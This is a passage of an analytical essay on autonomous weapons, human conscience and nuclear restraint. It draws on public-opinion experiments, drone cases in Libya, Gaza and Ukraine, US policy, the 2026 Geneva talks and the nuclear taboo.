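Nearly all of this evidence concerns remote-controlled drones. Walsh and Schulzke argue that these drones already protect soldiers so well that no weapon could gain more public support by protecting them better. If so, making the drones autonomous would not make a strike politically easier. Autonomy could still make a larger war politically easier if remote control often failed and the alternative was to send soldiers.

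### Nine countries on military AI

People might also object to autonomous weapons because a machine decides whom to kill. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate. The average ratings in four of the countries were:

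| Use of AI | UK | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 | 5.14 |
| Identify potential targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
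| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |

Fully autonomous killing received the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. People elsewhere were, on average, closer to accepting it than to rejecting it. The question described a defense system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which is probably one of the more acceptable uses of autonomous weapons. People might have given a lower rating to a weapon that searches for targets in a city.

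The same participants in these four countries strongly endorsed the principle behind a ban, giving an average rating above 6 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Many must have agreed with this and still found the autonomous defense system at least somewhat appropriate. Perhaps they did not think a system that destroys enemy units was deciding about life and death, or they thought national defense justified an exception.

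Jungherr and colleagues also tested which attitudes are linked to support for military AI. People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive, followed by those more willing to use military force in general. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together. It was linked to lower support for the fully autonomous system, but this link was about a quarter as strong as the one with expected benefits. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, possibly because they feared other countries would have it first.

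These are correlations, so they do not show that admiration for AI makes people accept autonomous weapons. But they suggest that campaigners cannot rely on the public's moral objection to stop the weapons. Many people object, but they often set the objection aside when they consider a particular military purpose.

### Americans who approve nuclear strikes

Survey experiments suggest that many Americans do not firmly oppose nuclear strikes. This weakens the argument that robots are more dangerous because voters object to them less than to nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. About 19 percent of participants preferred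 the nuclear strike when both options had the same chance of success, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to succeed.

Most people seem to have avoided the nuclear option only as long as another weapon worked as well. If they had been following a nuclear taboo, better odds of success should have made little difference to their answers. However, the scenario favored a nuclear strike, because the site was remote and destroying a terrorist bomb is an unusually strong reason to use one.

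Sagan and Valentino therefore tried a much harsher scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Participants read that Iran had attacked an American warship and that the United States had invaded in response. The president could continue the invasion, in which about 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent preferred it when it would kill two million. Roughly 60 percent of those given the two million figure said they would approve if the president chose the bomb.

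In the experiment, supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favor the nuclear strike, and some participants thought the Iranian people deserved it. People who want to punish a nation or save their own country's soldiers may believe they are acting morally, so the experiment gives reason to doubt that more conscience in war always means fewer deaths.

Later studies partly support these findings. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel, and again found considerable support for nuclear strikes that had military advantages. But other researchers found that small changes to the surveys could reduce support. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery argued in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) that Americans object more to bombing civilians when first prompted to think about law and ethics. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells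 found that participants were less willing to support a nuclear strike when given detailed information about its effects on people.

The critics show that many people have moral objections that a short questionnaire does not bring out. But a president who wanted to use the bomb would probably talk about American soldiers, not burned children, so the original scenario may be closer to a real appeal for support than the critics' versions. Still, the choice between the bomb and a bloody invasion is artificial, because in a real crisis opponents would propose other options and describe the victims.

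The Iranian scenario also suggests how robots might make nuclear war less likely. If people approve of dropping the bomb mainly because it would save 20,000 soldiers, a country that could send robots instead of soldiers would lose its main reason to drop it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the same country might be more willing to invade.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments on a more direct link between autonomy and nuclear weapons. They started from the problem that a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy both countries. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel, because the other driver then knows he must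 swerve to prevent a crash. A government might do something similar by letting a computer launch its weapons.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in *Out of the Loop* (2025). Participants imagined that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that President Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They then read that he had explicitly threatened a nuclear attack if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin would make the final decision to launch, and in the other a computer would make it automatically.

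Automation made the threat more believable. Participants put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon, if NATO ignored the warning, about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide. They were also more reluctant to defy Putin. Twenty percent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 11 percent when he kept control. But they also put the chance of a mistaken launch about 13 points higher.

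A second experiment on about 1,060 people used milder wording that did not explicitly give the computer the final decision. Automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

The third study involved 117 members of the British Parliament, whose views matter more in a crisis. They estimated the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at nearly 40 percent whether a person or a computer would decide, and they were not significantly more afraid of accidents with a computer. Even so, they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat if a computer would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

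If these results are right, a government could gain from removing human conscience from a nuclear decision, because an opponent who hopes that Putin would hesitate to kill millions has less reason to expect mercy from a computer. The country making the threat would benefit, while everyone would bear the risk of a mistaken launch. The experiments measured only how the targets of such a threat might react, not whether any leader would give up control to make one.

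### From opinions to decisions

Some evidence suggests that politicians listen to voters about war. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament, fearing the political consequences of defying voters, were more willing to use force when the public favored it. They also cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments in which leaders and ordinary people nearly always reacted in the same direction. But the two groups tend to differ more on some subjects, including nuclear weapons, so the surveys on Syria and Iran are a poor guide to what a president would do.

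Leaders also differ from one another. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, estimated how willing George W. Bush and Barack Obama were to take risks during the war in Afghanistan, based on the verbs in their public language. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Will Trump Wage War?* connects Obama's heavy use of drones to his aversion to risk, and says Bush was readier to send crewed aircraft. Drone strikes rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

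Personality can explain only part of this increase. According to Walsh and Schulzke, Bush launched about 36 drone strikes in Pakistan in 2008, after launching no more than four in any previous year. His character had presumably not changed much, but he had loosened the rules to allow attacks on groups of armed men whose identities were unknown. This suggests that the rules a government sets for its forces can matter more than its leader's attitude to risk.

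Most of the experiments also assume that the government has already proposed an attack. A new weapon may have its main effect earlier, by making officials consider attacks they would otherwise have dismissed. An article from CNAS (2018) notes that drones gave policymakers options where they previously had none, or had only more complicated ones. If the alternative to a drone strike was no strike, an experiment that compares drones with paratroopers will miss most of the effect of having drones. Voters also cannot object in time to a secret strike, and in an autocracy their objections may not matter.

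The experiments also don't show what would happen in a long war. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq all began with considerable public support, which fell as soldiers died. Robots might therefore do little to help a government start a war but make it much easier to continue one, because voters would no longer have the deaths of their own soldiers as a reason to demand peace.

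## Autonomous weapons in use, and the rules governments accept

Several armies already fight with weapons that use software to find or follow targets. For the argument about conscience, the important fact about each weapon is when a person can last stop the attack. An operator who watches a target until impact can change his mind at any time. If he loses contact with the weapon ten minutes before impact, he has to decide whether to spare the target by then, usually without knowing who is there.

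### Retreating soldiers in Libya

Dawes took the title of his 2021 article from an incident in Libya's civil war. In 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli used drones to attack forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from the area. A United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote in March 2021 that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down the retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that circles over an area, dives at a target and explodes. The panel added that such systems could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

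Many newspapers treated this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. But the panel gave the subject only a few lines in a very long report, and never wrote that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or that those in Libya had flown without an operator. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomy, but after the report came out, its chief executive said that the drone could not choose a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. His denial does not settle the matter either, because he had a commercial interest in protecting the product.

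Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets until they surrender, so only mercy could have protected them. If operators steered the drones by video, they could have spared any of the soldiers until the last few seconds, but if the drones found and attacked targets on their own, the last chance to spare anyone was at launch. No outsider has established which happened, so the case shows little more than that the weapon was present.

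### Israel's Lavender system

Lavender is an Israeli system for listing suspected militants in Gaza. People decided whether to bomb those on the list, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about it for an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. They told him the software rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

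According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 percent were right, and then approved the list for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. That is not a count of people wrongly killed, since the army did not attack everyone on the list, and the figure leaves out the relatives and neighbors who died when the army bombed targets in their homes. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

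The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack was lawful. In both accounts a person approved each attack, but they differ on how much that person checked. The army has not published records that would settle the dispute. The officers were anonymous, and *+972* is a persistent critic of Israeli policy, but the officers were describing their own conduct in a way that reflected badly on them.

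Several people could have stopped each attack, including the officer who reviewed the name and the pilot who dropped the bomb. One of the officers told *The Guardian* that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." Arkin hoped that machines would replace vengeful decisions with calm ones. If the officer is right, the software's lack of emotion made it easier for grieving people to approve killings.

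Lavender therefore complicates the arguments of both sides. It suggests that human approval may add very little restraint when the reviewer has 20 seconds per name and a quota to meet. But people made the most permissive choice without any machine when they set how many bystanders could die for one junior militant.

### Why jamming pushes out the operator

Small drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, and most of them depend on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone. Both armies jam these links by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, and a drone that loses its link usually crashes or misses. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends toward its target, when the operator needs it most.

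Software can steer a drone through the last part of its flight. The operator picks a target while the link to the drone still works, and the drone keeps following it after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An army without it would need roughly five times as many drones to do the same damage, so few armies fighting for survival would turn it down.

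A person still chooses the target with such guidance, but he can no longer call off the attack in the final seconds, when a soldier may raise his hands or a child may come out of a house. He would lose much more control if the drone searched for targets by itself, and jamming pushes armies toward such drones. If the enemy's jamming reaches several miles farther, the operator loses the link before he has seen any target, and the drone must either find one without him or fail. A drone with no link needs no person during the flight and sends no signals that could reveal where its operator is hiding. Armies can therefore remove the person for practical reasons, without anyone deciding that conscience gets in the way.

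Jamming does not make this inevitable. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, so the operator keeps control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

So far, armies have used machine vision on a large scale only in the final stage, after an operator has chosen the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Particle News' *Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test* relays one account of an exception. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told reporters in June 2026 that ten drones had flown in a "Terminator" mode in a single test two years earlier, seeking and attacking targets without human control. Later reconnaissance found a truck and "a couple" of Russian soldiers dead. If he is right, these are among the earliest known deaths from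 a fully autonomous drone. But he sells drones, and reconnaissance after the fact is weak evidence of what killed the soldiers.

Particle News notes that Ukraine's official doctrine bans fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. Yet Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, has described Ukrainian tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently. Officials may think the ban doesn't cover tests. A ban that a country imposes on itself is unlikely to last long once the tests go well and the enemy has no such rule.

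### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported in August that the drone had selected its own final target, citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, whose evidence Meduza summarizes. The drone flew in a group of about six, which carried cameras but transmitted no radio signals and had no antennas for communicating with an operator. Each drone seems to have chosen its target with a commercial minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) adds that investigators could read the object-recognition software because it was unencrypted.

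People had sent the drone to that gas station, and the software only had to pick out an object there. The Ukrainian experts believe its makers had trained it to recognize propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone could not get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached its target.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three Ukrainians were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. People had chosen the place and the kind of target, but they left the drone to find the tanks itself, so it counts as autonomous under the Geneva draft.

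The last chance to stop this attack was at launch, when nobody could have known who would be at the station. An operator with a video link might have seen the victims, but he might still have attacked. Cameras and human operators gave civilians little protection in Ukraine and Sudan. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators around Kherson, who watched their targets on live video, had deliberately attacked civilians. It counted almost 150 dead and called the attacks crimes against humanity. In Sudan, drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in 2026, according to UN figures in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), and people still control those drones from far away.

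Other operators may have spared people without leaving a record. But human operators carried out the worst known drone campaigns against civilians so far, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing human operators is the main danger.

### What outsiders can find out

From the ground, a drone looks much the same with or without an operator. Wreckage usually shows what a weapon could do, but not how its users flew it. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better than that from Libya because the Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, so nobody could have steered them by radio. But nearly all the Zaporizhzhia evidence came from Ukraine, which has strong reason to want foreign outrage at Russia. The reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but, as Meduza points out, wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article.

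Manufacturers exaggerate their weapons' autonomy to customers and play it down after a scandal. Armies that use AI to find targets have good reason to stress human control, and their critics have good reason to doubt it. Swissinfo reports that at a press conference before the autumn talks, neither the UN nor the Red Cross could confirm that anyone had ever used fully autonomous weapons. It also warns that AI reported on a battlefield may still be under human control. Yet the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Both statements can be true if the paper counts older weapons, such as the guns that defend ships.

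The most useful number would be how often operators call off a strike because of what they see on the screen, but no army seems to publish it. Some drone units could probably work it out from the large amount of video they record. Without it, field reports can show that operators have lost the chance to call off a strike, but not how often they would have done so.

### Machines that armies already trust

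Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that navies have relied on them for more than 40 years. In 1980, the US Navy began to install Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without an operator's command. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can work this way under human supervision.

These weapons have killed few people by mistake, but supervision has not always worked. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries in Iraq hit allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews could stop the missiles, but they had too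 little time and too little reason to doubt what their screens showed.

Even with these accidents, the record is good, and it is reasonable evidence against the view that every autonomous weapon will eventually go out of control. But it comes mostly from machines that shoot at missiles, often at sea. Shooting down a missile doesn't call for compassion, so removing the gunner removes little moral restraint, whereas it could remove much more from a weapon that searches a town for people.

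The defenders' claim about precision also has some support from Ukraine. A drone that reliably hits the truck its operator picked is less likely to hit the house next door. However, precision does not prevent the wrong target from being chosen. In Zaporizhzhia, better guidance would have taken the drone into the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people.

The benefit to soldiers is clearest with ground robots. In Ukraine they carry ammunition forward and wounded men back, along roads where drones attack almost anything that moves, and each trip spares a driver the risk. Some also fight. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present. People were steering these robots by remote control, so a person saw the surrender and held the attack. This partly answers the worry that nobody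 can surrender to a machine. But because a person still decided whether to attack, the episode is better evidence for remote control than for autonomy.

### The American directive

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main policy on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and American officials have said the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

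The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment in this sense can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. An officer who sends a drone to search a valley for tanks has therefore exercised judgment, even if he never sees the tanks or the people beside them. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon claimed that its rules already kept human judgment in decisions to kill. That is accurate on this reading, but all the judgment may come before the launch.

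The directive does more to prevent accidents. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The weapons must pass realistic tests, and if they cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must break it off or request new instructions. Supervised weapons that protect a base or ship from incoming attacks do not need the review if they do not target people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need, when the temptation to cut corners is likely to be strongest.

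None of this guarantees that someone will be able to show mercy to a particular person. The United States has made a firmer promise only about nuclear launches, where it says a human will stay in the loop. The directive is also easy to change, and the president ordered an update in June 2026. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

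### Geneva, November 2026

The expert group in Geneva finished three years of work on September 4, 2026, by adopting a report that set out elements of a possible agreement. According to a UN transcript, the group reached consensus on these elements "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the text as significantly watered down, but notes that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

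The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met from November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on limiting machines' ability to kill without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favor legally binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favor and only about a dozen opposed, according to Edwards' *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

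The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued the talks informally. The United States proposed discussing nonbinding guidelines for five years. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and nonbinding parts.

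Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. Over the next two years the members will "elaborate" an international instrument on the weapons, and experts will report back in 2028. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The members have not decided whether the instrument will be binding. Supporters of a treaty accepted the compromise because they feared getting no agreement at all. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had warned that failing to reach a deal would be terrible for the world and for the United Nations, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

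Russia has argued for years that the existing law of war is enough and that new limits could obstruct legitimate defense and useful technology. The United States has also maintained that existing law covers the weapons and that autonomy may reduce harm to civilians. It has not rejected discussion altogether, and in an earlier statement to the UN it called the Geneva expert group the "best forum" for work on the subject. Critics note that this forum gives it a veto. According to ABC News, both countries also want freedom to develop the weapons. Both voted against two UN resolutions on military AI in November 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

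Supporters of a treaty give several reasons, only some of which concern conscience. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies, that better technology could not fix this problem, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute stressed how easily the weapons could spread. She said that, unlike nuclear weapons, some are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even make. Her point is a reason to act quickly, but also a reason to doubt how much a treaty between governments could do.

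Russia's claim about existing law is partly right. The law of war already forbids attacks on a civilian gas station that serves no military purpose, and if the strike in Zaporizhzhia broke that rule, the problem was disobedience rather than a gap in the law. A new treaty might not have stopped it. Autonomy can also depend on software, so an inspector who examined a drone in a warehouse might not be able to tell whether it would later fly with an operator. But critics want someone to remain in a position to show mercy, which existing law does not require.

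A proposal by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, comes closer to doing so. Edwards reports that Türk wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, by design or in practice, and weapons whose effects people cannot predict or control. Such a ban would still allow Phalanx and would keep a person involved in the decisions where compassion matters most. It might not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, whose software was apparently searching for propane tanks.

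Some campaigners now want to leave the consensus process and write a treaty with whichever countries are willing. Governments did this with antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, though the landmine ban helped make the weapon disreputable even among countries that stayed out. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Countries in that position would probably be just as reluctant to give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams them.

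## How conscience and fear have restrained nuclear weapons

The claim that robots could be worse than nuclear weapons because they lack a conscience assumes that conscience does much to restrain the use of nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have them, but nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Many scholars attribute this to deterrence, because fear of retaliation gives governments a strong reason to hold back. Others give much of the credit to the nuclear taboo, the shared belief that using the weapons is illegitimate whatever the military gain. If fear explains most of the restraint, then it has never depended much on the moral check that robots would remove.

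### What deterrence explains

Deterrence convincingly explains why nuclear powers have shown restraint toward one another. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could destroy the other without losing its own cities. They were enemies for four decades but never went to war with each other. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, attributes their restraint in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to mutual vulnerability. It argues that decisions about nuclear use have had much less to do with morality than with national interest and domestic politics.

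But deterrence explains less about wars in which only one side had the bomb. In late 1950 Chinese troops drove American forces out of North Korea. China had no nuclear weapons and its Soviet ally had only a few, yet President Harry Truman did not use the bomb. The United States lost more than 58,000 soldiers in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan after nine years of fighting, but neither used nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, presumably confident that the British would not destroy Buenos Aires over them.

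In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) called deterrence "either wrong or incomplete" as an explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. She granted that luck had also played a part.

### What the taboo explains

In a later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) defined the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She stressed that the taboo is a belief about what is right, and that decades without nuclear war do not prove anyone holds it. A government might refrain for 80 years only because it never saw an advantage in a nuclear strike. Showing that a taboo exists requires evidence of what leaders thought and said.

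In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". Instead, a taboo against using them developed, which Tannenwald attributes mainly to a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without the bomb. The American government resisted the taboo because it wanted to keep the option of using the weapons, which counts against the theory that powerful states create moral rules only to suit themselves. The nuclear stalemate also helped, but in her account a tentative taboo had emerged before it.

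Some of the best evidence for a taboo against using nuclear weapons comes from people who found it inconvenient, because they were unlikely to complain about a restraint that did not exist. In February 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to the National Security Council about moral inhibitions on using the bomb. He wanted to break down what he considered a false distinction between nuclear and other weapons.

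Conscience may have restrained Truman as early as August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. According to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids". Japan could not retaliate in kind, so deterrence cannot explain the order. But Japan had offered to surrender conditionally that same day, which made stopping easier, and Truman's scruples had not prevented the first two bombings.

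Tannenwald's 2007 book, also titled *The Nuclear Taboo*, examines American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Moral and practical reasons are hard to separate in the later wars. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam, William Westmoreland, began secret planning for the possible use of nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson stopped it, apparently because he feared that China would enter the war. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study a nuclear attack on the Iraqi army. They found that seriously damaging a single division in the desert would take many small nuclear weapons, so deciding against such an attack would have required little conscience.

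No nuclear-armed country has had to choose between using its weapons and being conquered, so nobody knows whether the taboo would hold in that situation. The survey in *Atomic Aversion* suggests that it may be weak among the American public.

The taboo also works partly through self-interest. A president who feels no horror at nuclear weapons may still hold back because he would lose the support of allies and voters. His restraint then depends on other people's consciences. This matters for autonomous weapons because a taboo restrains the people who might order an attack, so it can work even when the weapon has no conscience, as with a nuclear missile. If governments came to regard autonomous killing as they regard nuclear war, the machines' lack of conscience would matter much less.

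A similar taboo against autonomous weapons would be harder to build, though, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a drone had an operator. Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line", and nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of the bomb

If fear of nuclear weapons prevents war, their spread to more countries might make war less likely. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended this conclusion in 1981 and debated it with Scott Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

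Waltz argued that leaders start wars when they expect to win with losses they can accept, and that nuclear weapons make it nearly impossible to expect this. Even a small arsenal can deter an attacker who cannot be sure of destroying every warhead, because the few that survive could destroy several of the attacker's cities. Even a cruel or reckless ruler can understand that danger. Waltz therefore thought that the slow spread of the bomb would make new nuclear states more careful.

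Sagan replied that military organizations, not calculating rulers, look after the weapons from day to day. Officers tend to see war as inevitable and may want to strike before a rival grows stronger. They follow routines, protect their services' interests and hide mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described how a guard at a Minnesota base during the Cuban missile crisis shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a Wisconsin airfield, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signaled that war had begun, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

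Both Waltz and Sagan can find support in the 1999 war between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir, fought a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. India ordered its air force not to cross the line that divides Kashmir, and the war stayed small, as Waltz would expect. But it was still a war between two nuclear powers, and Sagan thought Pakistani officers had felt safe enough to start it because they had nuclear weapons of their own.

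Neither Waltz nor Sagan relies much on conscience. Waltz trusts fear, while Sagan doubts that organizations turn fear into careful behavior. Sagan has the better evidence on the risk of accidents, since an 80-year record is too short to rule out an event that has a small chance of happening each year. Even if Waltz is right, his reasoning gives cause to worry about robots, because they reduce the losses that the side using them has to fear.

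### Arkhipov and Petrov

On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Inside, the temperature was above 45 degrees Celsius, the air was foul, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow.

Accounts of what followed differ. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have broken out and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, helped calm Savitsky. Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, American aircraft flew over with blinding searchlights and fired past the submarine, and Savitsky mistook this for an attack and ordered a dive.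 Arkhipov realized that the aircraft had not been trying to hit them. In both accounts, he persuaded a frightened captain to wait.

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet warning satellites. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were terrible. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported that the Americans had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but he had to report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to advise the Soviet leader.

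He told them it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He said later that he had been only about 50 percent sure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite warning.

Arkhipov and Petrov both doubted that an attack was happening. Neither refused to kill, although people often cite them as proof that conscience saved the world. Arkhipov never claimed that he would have spared American ships in a real war, and Petrov might have passed the warning on if he had believed his computers. Conscience may still have influenced how much proof they wanted. Someone who pictures millions of deaths is likely to look harder for a reason to doubt, and Petrov thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

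A programmer could build some of this caution into software, for example by requiring radar confirmation before it reports an attack. That would have worked in 1983, but only if someone had foreseen the problem, and the satellite system's designers had not foreseen the sunlight. So the cases are good evidence for keeping a person who can question a machine and has time to do so, but weaker evidence that people refuse to use nuclear weapons for moral reasons.

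### From the president's order to the key

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. This rule began partly as a restraint. When Truman stopped the atomic bombing in August 1945, he took the decision away from the generals, who had been free to drop further bombs as they became ready.

The procedure is short.

1. An officer who follows the president everywhere opens a briefcase with the war plans. The president may consult advisers but does not have to.
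2. The president chooses a plan and proves his identity to a military command center with codes from a card.
3. The command center sends a short coded order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers.
4. The crews check that the order is authentic. In an underground missile post, two officers then turn their keys at the same time. The missiles can leave their silos about five minutes after the president's order, and nobody can call them back.

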